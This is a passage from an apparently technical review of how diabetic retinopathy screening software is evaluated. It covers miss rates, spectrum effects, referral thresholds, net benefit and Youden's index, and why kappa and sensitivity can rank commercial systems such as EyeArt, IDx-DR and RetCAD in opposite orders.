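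Twelve of those 14 misses were eyes with macular oedema and at most mild retinopathy. The expert readers who saw only the handheld pictures also missed all 14, and Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the small area of retina that the camera covers. They add that none of these eyes needed immediate treatment. But a larger group of patients would probably include some who did.

### The miss rate in Google's Indian programme

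*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how many people with severe disease a system in everyday use fails to refer. The system, Google's ARDA, had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues drew a random sample of photographs from this screening about once a quarter between 2019 and 2023, and three US ophthalmologists graded each one. The analysis covered one photograph from each of 4,537 people at 45 sites, and the graders found severe or proliferative disease in 146 people.

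ARDA's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0%, with a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 people as moderate, but the programme also refers people with moderate disease, so all four still received a referral. Brant and colleagues therefore report a "clinically important miss rate", the share of people with the disease whom the system did not refer to an ophthalmologist at all, of 0%. For sight-threatening disease, which adds macular oedema, the rate was 3.7%, and all the missed cases were macular oedema.

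This is a better safety measure than ordinary sensitivity because it counts the outcome that does the most harm. But zero misses among 146 people is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 2.5%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease since 2019. If the true miss rate were 2.5%, the programme would have missed more than 500 others. The sample also excluded photographs on which the three graders could not agree, and the accuracy figures exclude the 596 that the graders found ungradable. Both kinds of photograph are probably harder for software too.

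A system could also achieve a miss rate of 0% by referring everybody. ARDA graded 674 of the 4,537 people as moderate or worse and called another 947 photographs ungradable, and the programme's rules send both groups to an ophthalmologist. At least 36% of the people therefore qualified for referral, although fewer than 4% of those with gradable photographs had severe or proliferative disease. An evaluator should ask for the share of people referred alongside any miss rate. The miss rate also doesn't measure urgency. The four people whom ARDA graded as moderate counted as successes even if they waited too long for an appointment.

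### How the mix of severity moves the overall figure

As with the invented test sets, a real system's overall sensitivity depends on how many of the referable cases are severe. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that tests make most of their errors on people close to the line between disease and no disease, so a group with many borderline cases produces many misses. In the paper's simulations, one test had a sensitivity of 85% in a population with many people near the line and 98% in one where the diseased and the healthy were further apart, although 20% of people had the disease in both.

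A study of EyeArt, an American system, provides the data to calculate the size of the effect in retinopathy screening. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) analysed 101,710 visits to 404 primary care clinics. The software flagged 18,917 of 20,720 visits by people with referable disease, a sensitivity of 91.3%. For severe or proliferative disease, it flagged 5,363 of 5,446 visits (98.5%). Subtracting these leaves 15,274 visits, nearly all for moderate disease, of which the software flagged 13,554 (88.7%). The table applies the 98.5% and 88.7% rates to different mixes of the two groups.

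| Share of referable cases that are severe or proliferative | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None, as in Lodi | 88.7% |
| 10% | 89.7% |
| 26%, as in the EyeArt study | 91.3% |
| 50% | 93.6% |

A developer could gain about five points without improving the software, by testing it where half the cases are advanced rather than where none are. Many competing products differ by less than that. Trial designers sometimes change the mix of cases on purpose. In the IDx-DR trial, Abràmoff and colleagues corrected the specificity for the high-risk people they had added, but not the sensitivity, because they wanted more cases of severe disease.

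Adjusting predictive values for local prevalence is not enough, because sensitivity and specificity can also differ between populations. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a test with 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, measured on clear-cut hospital cases and healthy controls. At a prevalence of 10%, those figures imply that 78% of positive results are correct. In a general population, the same test has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, so only 50% of positive results are correct at the same prevalence.

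### Reporting sensitivity by grade

The remedy is to calculate sensitivity separately for each grade above the referral line, and again for macular disease. The denominator is the number of patients the reference standard places at that grade, and the numerator is the number of those patients the system would send to a specialist for any reason, including an ungradable photograph. Each sensitivity needs its own exact confidence interval. A health service can then set a minimum sensitivity for proliferative disease. It can also estimate its overall sensitivity by weighting the results to match the mix of grades among its own referable patients, as with the rates by grade in the section on test sets.

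Published reports often leave out the counts needed to calculate sensitivity for each grade. The *STARD 2015* checklist (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) includes the distribution of severity among people with the disease and a table of test results against the reference standard. Researchers can meet both items with a list of grades and a separate two-by-two table, which don't show the grades of the missed cases. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that AEYE-DS detected everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, but not how many people that was. The lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would be 69% with 10 people and 96% with 100.

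The main practical difficulty is small numbers. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes part of the EyeArt trial, in which 973 eyes had both a software result and an expert grade. Of these, 183 had moderate disease, 1 had severe disease and 11 had proliferative disease. Even if the software detected all 11 proliferative cases, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would be 71.5%. To show that sensitivity for proliferative disease is above 90%, a study needs at least 36 people with it and no misses. The IDx-DR trial had 16 such people, and the system flagged all of them, which gives a lower limit of 79%.

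A researcher can reach 36 by adding known cases from eye clinics, which distorts the results little when each grade has its own row. Proliferative disease may still be more obvious in hospital patients than in cases that screening picks up early, so the report should state where the extra cases came from.

The row for grade 2 may need splitting, because missing the mildest retinopathy in that grade (ETDRS level 35) matters less in an English programme than in an American clinic. All the retinopathy that IDx-DR missed in its original trial was at level 35, and so was all the retinopathy that AEYE-DS missed.

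Researchers should also avoid re-examining only the cases that the software missed, because this can raise sensitivity but never lower it. An expert reviewed the 83 visits with severe or proliferative disease that EyeArt had not flagged and agreed with the original grade in only 16. Bhaskaranand and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company that makes EyeArt, conclude that the system missed less than 0.3% of such cases. But the expert did not review the 5,363 such visits that EyeArt had flagged, some of which the original graders had probably overgraded too. The sensitivity based on the original grades, 98.5%, is therefore safer to use. The software could not read the photographs from another 342 visits with severe or proliferative disease, and the 98.5% figure assumes that the clinic refers these people.

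## Setting the referral threshold

Most retinopathy systems calculate a score for each photograph, and the clinic refers the patient if the score reaches a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the clinic misses fewer people with disease but refers more people without it. The developer usually chooses the threshold, although the health service and its patients bear the consequences.

### One model with two thresholds

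In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, a well-known early study from Google, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to estimate the probability that each photograph showed referable disease. They defined referable disease as ICDR grade 2 or worse, or hard exudates near the centre of the macula. Newer systems have replaced the network, but few studies show the effect of a threshold as clearly.

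The researchers used their development photographs to set two thresholds. They chose the first to match the specificity of ophthalmologists, about 98%, to compare the network with people. They chose the second to reach a sensitivity of 97%, because they considered high sensitivity a prerequisite for screening. They then applied both thresholds to two new sets of photographs.

| Threshold | EyePACS-1 (8,788 images): sensitivity, specificity | Messidor-2 (1,745 images): sensitivity, specificity |
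|---|---|---|
| First, for high specificity | 90.3%, 98.1% | 87.0%, 98.5% |
| Second, for high sensitivity | 97.5%, 93.4% | 96.1%, 93.9% |

Suppose the EyePACS-1 rates held for 1,000 people, 100 of whom had referable disease. The first threshold would detect about 90 of them and raise 17 false alarms. The second would detect about 7 more cases and raise about 42 more false alarms, or roughly six for each extra case.

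The number of false alarms for each extra case found depends on how common the disease is. In the Lodi clinic, where 2.4% of people had referable disease, the same change of threshold would produce about 27 false alarms for each extra case.

### Why the AUC cannot choose a threshold

Each threshold gives a sensitivity and a false positive rate. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which starts at the strictest threshold, where the system flags nobody, and ends where it flags everybody. The curve usually rises steeply at first, because the highest scores belong mostly to people with disease, and then flattens as the remaining cases become harder to separate from healthy eyes.

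The AUC is the area under this curve. Gulshan and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.991 on EyePACS-1, which means a randomly chosen referable image had a 99.1% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one without referable disease. Both thresholds lie on the same curve, so the AUC can't be used to choose between them.

A system can also have an excellent AUC and a harmful threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes what would happen if all of a model's predicted risks were divided by ten. The order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk of cancer would appear to have a 4% risk and might decline a biopsy. For similar reasons, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues,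 2024) states that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

A perfect sensitivity can be just as uninformative, since any developer can eliminate misses by lowering the threshold far enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) makes this point about claims that a new method misses no patients, and recommends comparing misses, false alarms and the amount of human review together.

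### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

To choose a point on the curve, a health service has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. Lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile as long as the extra cases it finds are worth more than the extra false alarms. The best threshold is the one where the two are equal:

ROC slope = [(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

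The slope is the gain in sensitivity for each small increase in the false positive rate. "Cost" covers every kind of harm, including lost sight, worry, travel and clinic time. The cost of a miss is how much more harm results from sending a person with disease home than from referring them, and the cost of a false alarm is how much more harm results from referring a healthy person than from sending them home.

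If 10% of people have referable disease and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best slope is 9 × 1/10, or 0.9. Between Gulshan and colleagues' two thresholds, sensitivity rose by 7.2 points and the false positive rate by 4.7, an average slope of about 1.5. The second threshold is better, and a lower one might be better still. If a miss is only three times as bad, the best slope is 3, and the service should use the first threshold or a stricter one.

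The next table gives the total cost of each threshold for 1,000 people at the same prevalence, counted in false alarms.

| One miss is as bad as | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 false alarms | 46 | 67 |
| 6 false alarms | 75 | 74 |
| 10 false alarms | 114 | 84 |
| 20 false alarms | 211 | 109 |

The two thresholds are equally good when a miss is as bad as about 5.9 false alarms. A service that is sure that a miss outweighs well over 6 false alarms can choose between them without settling on an exact ratio. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, similarly argues that a rough judgement about which error matters more is often enough.

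The right referral threshold depends on how the service uses the software. A programme whose graders check every flag should set a lower threshold than a clinic with no human reader, because its false alarms do much less harm. A single penalty for missed cases also averages the harm of missing moderate disease with that of missing proliferative disease.

### Net benefit

Vickers and colleagues suggest getting this figure by asking doctors how many people they would be willing to test or treat to find one who has the disease. A doctor who would refer ten people to find one case accepts nine false alarms for each real case, and should refer anyone whose risk is at least 10%. This 10% is the threshold probability.

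Net benefit combines that preference with a system's results:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Here *w* is the odds at the threshold probability. At a threshold probability of 10%, *w* is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one case found. With 10% prevalence, Gulshan and colleagues' first threshold has a net benefit of 0.088 and the second 0.091. The second is as good as a system that found 91 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. Referring nobody has a net benefit of zero, and in this example so does referring everybody, because the 900 false alarms cancel out the 100 cases. At a threshold probability of 25%, where three false alarms cancel out one case, the first threshold is better, at 0.085 against 0.078.

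Doctors will disagree about the threshold probability. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave values from 5% to 40% for a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Analysts usually respond by calculating net benefit across the plausible range and checking whether the preferred option changes.

A service that settles on 10% can enter 0.1 as the software's threshold only if the scores are accurate probabilities, so that disease is present in 10% of the people who score 0.1. The ovarian model underestimated risk in the group that Van Calster and colleagues studied. If a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold with the least total harm was a predicted risk of 6%, not 10%. Some retinopathy scores are not probabilities, so the evaluator has to find the threshold from results on graded photographs.

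### The exchange rate hidden in Youden's index

Many researchers avoid weighing missed cases against unnecessary referrals by choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index gives equal weight to a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity, even though they usually represent different numbers of people.

Youden's index is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. By the rule above, that threshold is best only if a miss is as bad as (1 − prevalence) / prevalence false alarms. Anyone who uses the index to set the threshold therefore weighs misses against false alarms according to prevalence alone.

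| Prevalence of referable disease | False alarms that Youden's index treats as equal to one miss |
|---|---|
| 2.4% | 41 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

Smits uses invented results for 120 people to demonstrate the problem, treating misses and false alarms as equally serious. The highest of three thresholds is best at a prevalence of 25%, and the middle one is best at 75%, but Youden's index selects the middle one both times. Van Calster and colleagues reject using the index to choose medical thresholds because sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important.

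Smits is less strict and warns only against using the index by default. In a screening population with little disease, the index gives much more weight to a miss than to a false alarm, which may suit a service where a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment. The service should still check how many false alarms this weighting allows for each miss avoided, because an eye clinic with a long waiting list might not accept 41.

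Even with weights added to the index, the trade-off between misses and false alarms still depends on the share of positive images. Uddin and colleagues set the threshold of their first stage, which separates healthy eyes from the rest, by maximising twice the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. About 29% of their test images showed retinopathy or were ungradable, so this rule treated one miss as equal to about five false alarms. In a clinic where that share was 10%, the same rule would treat one miss as equal to 18 false alarms.

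### Three thresholds for RetCAD in a German diabetes centre

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared thresholds on 1,716 patients at a specialist diabetes centre in Karlsburg, Germany. Staff photographed the patients' eyes without dilating the pupils. Ophthalmologists then examined all of them after dilation, and 313 (18%) had more than mild retinopathy.

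The researchers tested two systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD. IDx-DR puts patients into categories whose boundaries the clinic cannot change. IDx-DR could not analyse the photographs of 438 people (25.5%), and another 133 had missing or incomplete images. RetCAD gives a severity score from 0 to 5. It produced a score for all 1,618 people with a photograph, although it flagged some poor images for rejection.

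RetCAD's score is continuous, so the researchers could try three thresholds. The first was 2, the manufacturer's boundary for moderate disease, and the second was 1.02, given by Youden's index. They chose the third, 0.1, after considering local resources and the risk they were prepared to accept, and called it the Greifswald modification. The counts of misses and false alarms below are calculated from the published percentages and cover only people whose photographs were read. The referrals also include everyone without a result.

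| Reader and threshold | Sensitivity, specificity | Missed (severe disease) | False alarms | Total referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetCAD, manufacturer's | 70.4%, 93.9% | 79 (13) | 83 | 369 |
| RetCAD, Youden | 86.9%, 82.7% | 35 (8) | 234 | 564 |
| RetCAD, Greifswald | 93.6%, 69.1% | 17 (2) | 418 | 766 |
| IDx-DR | 90.2%, 83.0% | 18 (2) | 164 | 900 |
| Ophthalmologist reading the photographs | 78.2%, 99.4% | 42 (4) | 6 | 656 |

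(The paper's text gives slightly different totals for two of the RetCAD thresholds, 80 misses instead of 79 and 15 instead of 17.)

RetCAD detected 44 more people with referable disease at the Youden threshold than at the manufacturer's threshold, but raised 151 more false alarms, or 3.4 per extra case. Switching from the Youden threshold to the Greifswald threshold detected another 18 people and raised 184 more false alarms, or 10 per extra case. The number of false alarms per extra case tripled because the ROC curve had flattened, but 6 of those 18 people had severe disease.

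The best threshold depends on the exchange rate, meaning the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss. At a rate of 9, Youden's threshold has a slightly higher net benefit than the Greifswald threshold, equivalent to finding 206 cases rather than 204. At a rate of 19, the Greifswald threshold has the higher net benefit, equivalent to 228 cases rather than 220. The manufacturer's threshold has the lowest net benefit of the three at both rates. The Greifswald threshold misses the fewest people but has the lowest Youden's index of the three.

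Of the 900 people referred with IDx-DR, the system flagged only 329. The other 571 needed an examination because they had no result. Poschkamp and colleagues report a sensitivity of 52.7% across all patients, but this counts people without a result as missed. If the clinic refers them, as the researchers assume when they count referrals, 295 of the 313 people with referable disease (94%) reach an ophthalmologist. Changing the threshold cannot help people without photographs, and 46 of the 98 people whom staff could not photograph at all had referable disease.

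These results probably overstate somewhat how well the two new thresholds perform, because the researchers chose them using the same patients they used to measure performance. About two thirds of all eyes scored between 0 and 0.1, just below the Greifswald threshold. If another camera raised scores even slightly, the number of referrals could rise sharply.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

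Choosing a referral threshold on the test set exaggerates performance, just as tuning grade cut-points there does. Gulshan and colleagues avoided this by fixing both of their thresholds beforehand. With one, they aimed for 97% sensitivity and got 97.5% on one test set and 96.1% on the other.

A service can reset a threshold locally by choosing a new one on part of its sample and testing it on the rest. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), a study of neural networks for another eye disease, set a new threshold on a random 10% of each new dataset (48 to 102 images) and compared it with the old one on the other 90%. It repeated the random split 200 times. The study chose the new threshold using Youden's index, but a service could use its own exchange rate instead.

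Such small samples cannot guarantee much about sensitivity in new patients. *OraRefer* (2026), a paper on screening for mouth cancer, gives 29 as the minimum number of people with disease needed to set a threshold that has, with 95% confidence, at least 90% sensitivity for new patients. That is enough because a threshold with only 90% sensitivity would have less than a 5% chance of flagging all 29. Guaranteeing 95% sensitivity takes 59. At Lodi's prevalence, a clinic would have to screen about 1,200 people to find 29 with referable disease.

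With only 29 people, the service must also set the threshold at the lowest score among them. If one person's score is unusually low, the service could end up referring a large share of its healthy patients. A larger sample allows a higher threshold with the same guarantee.

### Using the most probable grade as the referral rule

Many systems give a probability for each of the five grades and report the most probable one. If a clinic refers everyone whose reported grade is 2 or worse, nobody has chosen how probable referable disease must be before a person is referred. Suppose the probabilities for one person are 10% for grade 0, 40% for grade 1, 35% for grade 2, 10% for grade 3 and 5% for grade 4. The system reports grade 1, so the clinic does not refer the person, although the probability of referable disease is 50%.

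The developer can avoid this by adding up the probabilities for grades 2 to 4 and comparing the total with a threshold. If the system also has to give a grade, the developer can follow Krause and colleagues, who checked the worst grade first. If the probability of proliferative disease was above a threshold, their algorithm gave grade 4. If not, it checked severe, moderate and mild disease in turn, each against its own threshold. The team chose each threshold to reach a target sensitivity on images set aside for tuning.

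This made the algorithm grade too high far more often than too low. Of its 56 errors of two or more grades, 53 were too high. A referral service may want that, but it lowers the system's QWK somewhat. Tuning for QWK can instead reduce sensitivity for referral. The stricter first stage that raised Uddin and colleagues' QWK to 0.825 would have lowered sensitivity from 83.2% to 79.5% and raised specificity from 94.7% to 96.9%. It would also have stopped another 1,320 images with retinopathy, most of them mild or moderate. Uddin and colleagues presented this threshold only as an illustration, because they had found it on the test images.

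### Ignoring what the eye clinic can absorb

In *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied one retinopathy model's thresholds to produce 1,100 pairs of sensitivity and specificity. They then simulated 30 years of yearly screening for 251,535 people with diabetes in China. They defined referable disease as R2 or worse on the English scale, without macular disease, and counted people with ungradable photographs as flagged.

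The threshold that Wang and colleagues call the most accurate had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%. The most cost-effective threshold had 96.3% and 80.4%. It cost an extra 14.8 million US dollars and gained 839 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), or about 17,700 dollars for each. Wang and colleagues accepted up to 30,828 dollars for each, which is three times China's output per person. With a limit equal to output per person, the best pair was 94.4% and 86.3%. Their preferred threshold therefore depended partly on how much they would pay for health. Even under the higher limit, it had only a 55% chance of being the best choice once they allowed for uncertainty in the model.

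At a prevalence of 8%, one round of screening at the most cost-effective threshold would miss 604 fewer cases than at the most accurate one, but produce 16,909 more false alarms, or 28 for each extra case detected. Wang and colleagues assume that half of all referred people attend and that an ophthalmologist can examine about 60 a day. On those assumptions, the extra false alarms would take one ophthalmologist about 140 working days.

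The simulation includes the cost of those examinations but no limit on how many the clinics can provide. Where capacity is short, extra referrals delay everyone in the queue, including people with proliferative disease, so each false alarm causes harm beyond its simulated cost. An evaluator should therefore calculate the number of referrals at each threshold before considering cost-effectiveness. If the Karlsburg centre could have examined only 600 of its 1,716 patients, it could have used Youden's threshold but not the Greifswald one.

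A service short of specialists can add human graders instead of raising the threshold. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 economic studies, includes an analysis of Singapore's national programme. With software alone, sensitivity was 89.9% and specificity 81.8%. When people checked the images the software had flagged, specificity rose to 99.6%, sensitivity stayed the same, and the cost per person fell from 66 to 62 dollars. The analysis assumed that the graders never overturned a correct flag, which is optimistic. A narrower option is to send graders only the cases the software is uncertain about. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, this preserved much higher specificity among the remaining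 cases than lowering the threshold until there were no misses.

### A certified threshold or a local one

Some manufacturers fix the threshold, so users of DAIRET and IDx-DR cannot change it. The main argument for this is that a trial measures sensitivity and specificity at one threshold, so a clinic that changes it no longer knows how the system will perform. Fixing the threshold also prevents managers from quietly raising it to shorten a waiting list, and lets regulators compare results from different sites. Small clinics also rarely have enough patients with disease to choose a better threshold.

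The argument for adjusting the threshold locally is that prevalence, costs and photographs differ between services. Wang and colleagues found that the most cost-effective sensitivity was 96.9% in China's cities but 94.7% in its rural areas, where referable disease was less common and travel to a hospital cost more. Scores can also shift with new cameras or patients, so the same threshold can give a different sensitivity. In Karlsburg, RetCAD at its original threshold would have missed 79 of the 267 photographed people with referable disease.

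Van Calster and colleagues raise a related objection to minimum sensitivities such as "at least 90%". Depending on specificity and prevalence, the same minimum can require very different thresholds, and a service can meet it without considering how many unnecessary referrals it takes to detect the last few cases. This is a good reason not to choose a threshold by aiming for the minimum, but a weaker reason to abolish minimums, because they protect patients from services that would give too little weight to missed cases.

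Poschkamp and colleagues would let a service set its threshold once, during initial validation on a representative sample, but not keep adjusting it in routine use. Manufacturers could make this safer by testing two or three thresholds in the original trial, as Gulshan and colleagues did, and publishing the results for each. A service could then choose among settings with known performance, using its own prevalence, exchange rate and clinic capacity. If none suited its patients, it could set a new threshold on one local sample and test it on another before using it for referrals.

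## Why the scores can rank the same systems in opposite orders

Suppose two models grade the same 1,000 people, 200 of whom have referable disease (ICDR grade 2 or worse, not counting macular edema). Model A would rank well ahead on QWK, with 0.965 against Model B's 0.830, but it misses 60 of the 200 people who need a specialist, while Model B misses 4. The table shows how each invented model graded people at each reference grade.

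| Reference grade | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 690 graded 0, 10 graded 1 | 640 graded 0, 60 graded 2 |
| 1 | 100 | All graded 1 | 60 graded 1, 40 graded 2 |
| 2 | 140 | 60 graded 1, 80 graded 2 | 4 graded 1, 126 graded 2, 10 graded 3 |
| 3 | 30 | All graded 3 | 15 graded 2, 15 graded 3 |
| 4 | 30 | All graded 4 | 10 graded 2, 10 graded 3, 10 graded 4 |

For referral, Model A has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 100%. Model B has 98% and 87.5%.

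### Where the penalties come from

QWK penalizes each error by the square of the number of grades it is off. The next table groups the errors by their effect on referral and totals the penalties.

| Type of error | Model A: people | Model A: penalty | Model B: people | Model B: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed referral | 60 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| False alarm | 0 | 0 | 100 | 280 |
| Wrong grade, right referral decision | 10 | 10 | 45 | 75 |
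| Total | 70 | 70 | 149 | 359 |

The penalty expected by chance is similar for the two models (2,013 and 2,114), so the gap in QWK comes almost entirely from the totals in the last row.

Model A's 60 misses are all moderate eyes graded as mild. Each is one grade out and adds one penalty point, and together they lower QWK by only 0.03. Model B graded 60 healthy eyes as moderate. Each of these errors is two grades out and adds four points, so together they account for 240 of Model B's 359 points. In this comparison, QWK penalizes sending a healthy person to a specialist four times as heavily as sending home a person with moderate disease. Few eye doctors would agree with that weighting.

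Another 75 of Model B's points come from people it referred correctly but graded wrongly. Some of these errors matter because Model B recognised only 10 of the 30 people with proliferative disease, and the other 20 might wait too long for an appointment. Model A graded all 30 correctly. A service that sorts referrals by urgency would have good reason to prefer Model A's grading of advanced disease, even though the service could not accept Model A's decisions about who to refer.

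Reducing both matrices to "refer" and "don't refer" before calculating kappa doesn't remove the conflict. With only two categories, every error is one step long, so QWK and unweighted kappa are equal. Both are 0.79 for Model A and 0.72 for Model B, because Model A makes 60 referral errors and Model B makes 104. Squared penalties made the reversal larger, but Model A would still have the higher kappa without them.

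### Published models with conflicting scores

The stricter first stage that Uddin and colleagues tried raised QWK and lowered sensitivity for referral for the same reason. The final stage of their system, which assigns the grades, cannot output grade 0, so it misgrades every healthy eye that reaches it, 36% of them by two grades or more. These healthy eyes made up 43.5% of the system's errors, while diseased eyes stopped by the first stage made up 22.5%. A stricter first stage therefore removes many errors that QWK penalizes heavily and adds mostly errors that it penalizes lightly. Uddin and colleagues kept the more lenient setting because they thought a screening service would care more about the missed disease.

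*A hybrid CNN-GNN and multitask learning pipeline for improving mild diabetic retinopathy* (Harjanto, Sholikah and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard network with one trained to recognise mild disease better, using images from Messidor-2. The standard network had the higher average QWK, 0.689 against 0.662, but the new one recognised up to 76% of the mild cases, against 52%. This is weak evidence that the two scores can rank systems in opposite orders, because the test set had only 27 mild images, the two percentages come from the best of five training runs, and the difference in QWK is smaller than the variation between runs.

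The conflict is much clearer in *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System for the Referral* (2025), which compares a new system, RAIS-DR, with the commercial system EyeArt. For referable disease, RAIS-DR had 89% sensitivity and 96% specificity, while EyeArt had 98% sensitivity and 74% specificity. The published predictive values imply that about 6% of the images showed referable disease. At that prevalence, kappa would be about 0.68 for RAIS-DR and 0.25 for EyeArt, although EyeArt missed far fewer cases. Compared with RAIS-DR, EyeArt raised about 38 extra false alarms for each extra case it found.

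The paper also reports F1, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value, as 98 for RAIS-DR and 85 for EyeArt. These values match the published rates only if F1 was calculated for recognising images *without* referable disease. For detecting the disease, F1 would be about 72 for RAIS-DR and 32 for EyeArt. RAIS-DR still leads, but reading 98 as a measure of disease detection would greatly overstate its performance.

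### Eight systems on the same screening visits

The largest comparison of commercial systems comes from the North East London screening programme. Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 manufacturers whose software was certified for sale in Europe or might soon be, and eight took part. The researchers ran all eight systems on their own secure server, using photographs from every screening visit in 2021 and 2022. After they removed visits with incomplete grading, 201,438 visits by 126,365 people remained. The manufacturers had not trained their systems on these photographs and could not see the human grades. The reference standard was the programme's final grade for the worse eye, based on grading by up to three people.

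The eight systems may be better than the market as a whole. *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025) reports that one reason manufacturers gave for withdrawing was doubt that their software would perform well on the data.

Referable disease means R2, R3 or M1 under the English definition. Of the visits with gradable photographs, 24,479 (12.5%) had referable disease and 171,337 did not. The table below shows the published sensitivities and false positive rates. Rudnicka and colleagues did not report kappa, so the last two columns are calculated here from their rates and counts.

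| System | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Kappa, referable disease | Kappa, any retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
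| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 0.35 | 0.42 |

NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup are the three most sensitive systems, but they rank last, fifth and seventh by kappa for referable disease. MONA ranks first by kappa, although its sensitivity is below the 85% that the English programme expects of its human graders.

It is reasonable to count the 5,622 visits with ungradable photographs as needing referral, because those people need a further examination. Doing so lowers MONA's sensitivity to 75.2%, the lowest of the eight systems, but its kappa of 0.51 is still the highest. EyeArt also overtakes NEC as the most sensitive system, at 97.8% against 95.9%.

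### A positive result meant any retinopathy

These kappas are partly unfair to the systems, because Rudnicka and colleagues were testing them as a filter before human grading. A positive result meant any sign of retinopathy, photographs the software could not assess, or a technical failure. A system that flagged someone with mild retinopathy and a healthy macula worked as intended, but the visit counts as a false alarm for referable disease. There were 39,668 such visits.

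In the last column of the table, which uses any retinopathy as the target, EyeArt's kappa doubles to 0.57, close to the leading three systems. NEC, which flagged 61.4% of people with no retinopathy, stays last. The different target therefore explains most of EyeArt's low position but little of NEC's.

The next table gives the share of visits that each system flagged at each reference grade.

| System | No retinopathy (131,669) | Mild, macula clear (39,668) | Mild with maculopathy (18,620) | R2 (3,881) | R3, proliferative (1,978) |
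|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 61.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| EyeArt | 26.4% | 84.5% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 50.6% | 91.9% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| OphtAI | 13.2% | 66.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 60.8% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 54.3% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| MONA | 4.3% | 44.1% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 46.1% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% |

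Mild retinopathy with maculopathy made up 76% of referable cases, so overall sensitivity mostly measures how well each system detects those cases. The systems rank differently on proliferative disease. Retmarker has the lowest overall sensitivity but flagged more proliferative cases than OphtAI, which ranks fourth overall. A buyer worried mainly about sudden sight loss would look at the last column, where the systems differ by less than four points.

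The target also affects the comparison with people. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the eight systems did as well as or better than primary graders on R2 and R3. The graders had judged 95.8% of proliferative cases to be referable, and every system flagged at least that share. But the graders had recorded some retinopathy in 98.4% of those cases, which is the fairer comparison for a system that flags any retinopathy. Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi did better than that. (Both comparisons favour the graders somewhat, because their own grades sometimes became the final ones.)

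### The price of one more case

Neither ranking tells a buyer which system to choose. To decide, the buyer needs to know how many extra false alarms come with each extra case:

| Change of system | Extra referable cases found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA to EyeArt | About 3,400 | About 45,000 | 13 |
| MONA to NEC | About 3,500 | About 96,000 | 27 |
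| EyeArt to NEC | About 120 | About 51,000 | Roughly 400 |

The last figure is rough because the two sensitivities differ by only half a percentage point, so rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 350 to 520.

Each false alarm in this programme adds one human reading. If the service would accept 13 extra readings to find one more referable case, it should prefer EyeArt to MONA, although EyeArt ranks four places lower on kappa. NEC is hard to justify because it becomes the better choice only if the service would accept about 400 extra readings per additional case. On these figures, none of the other five systems is the best option, however many extra readings the service would accept per additional case, though Remidio and OphtAI come close.

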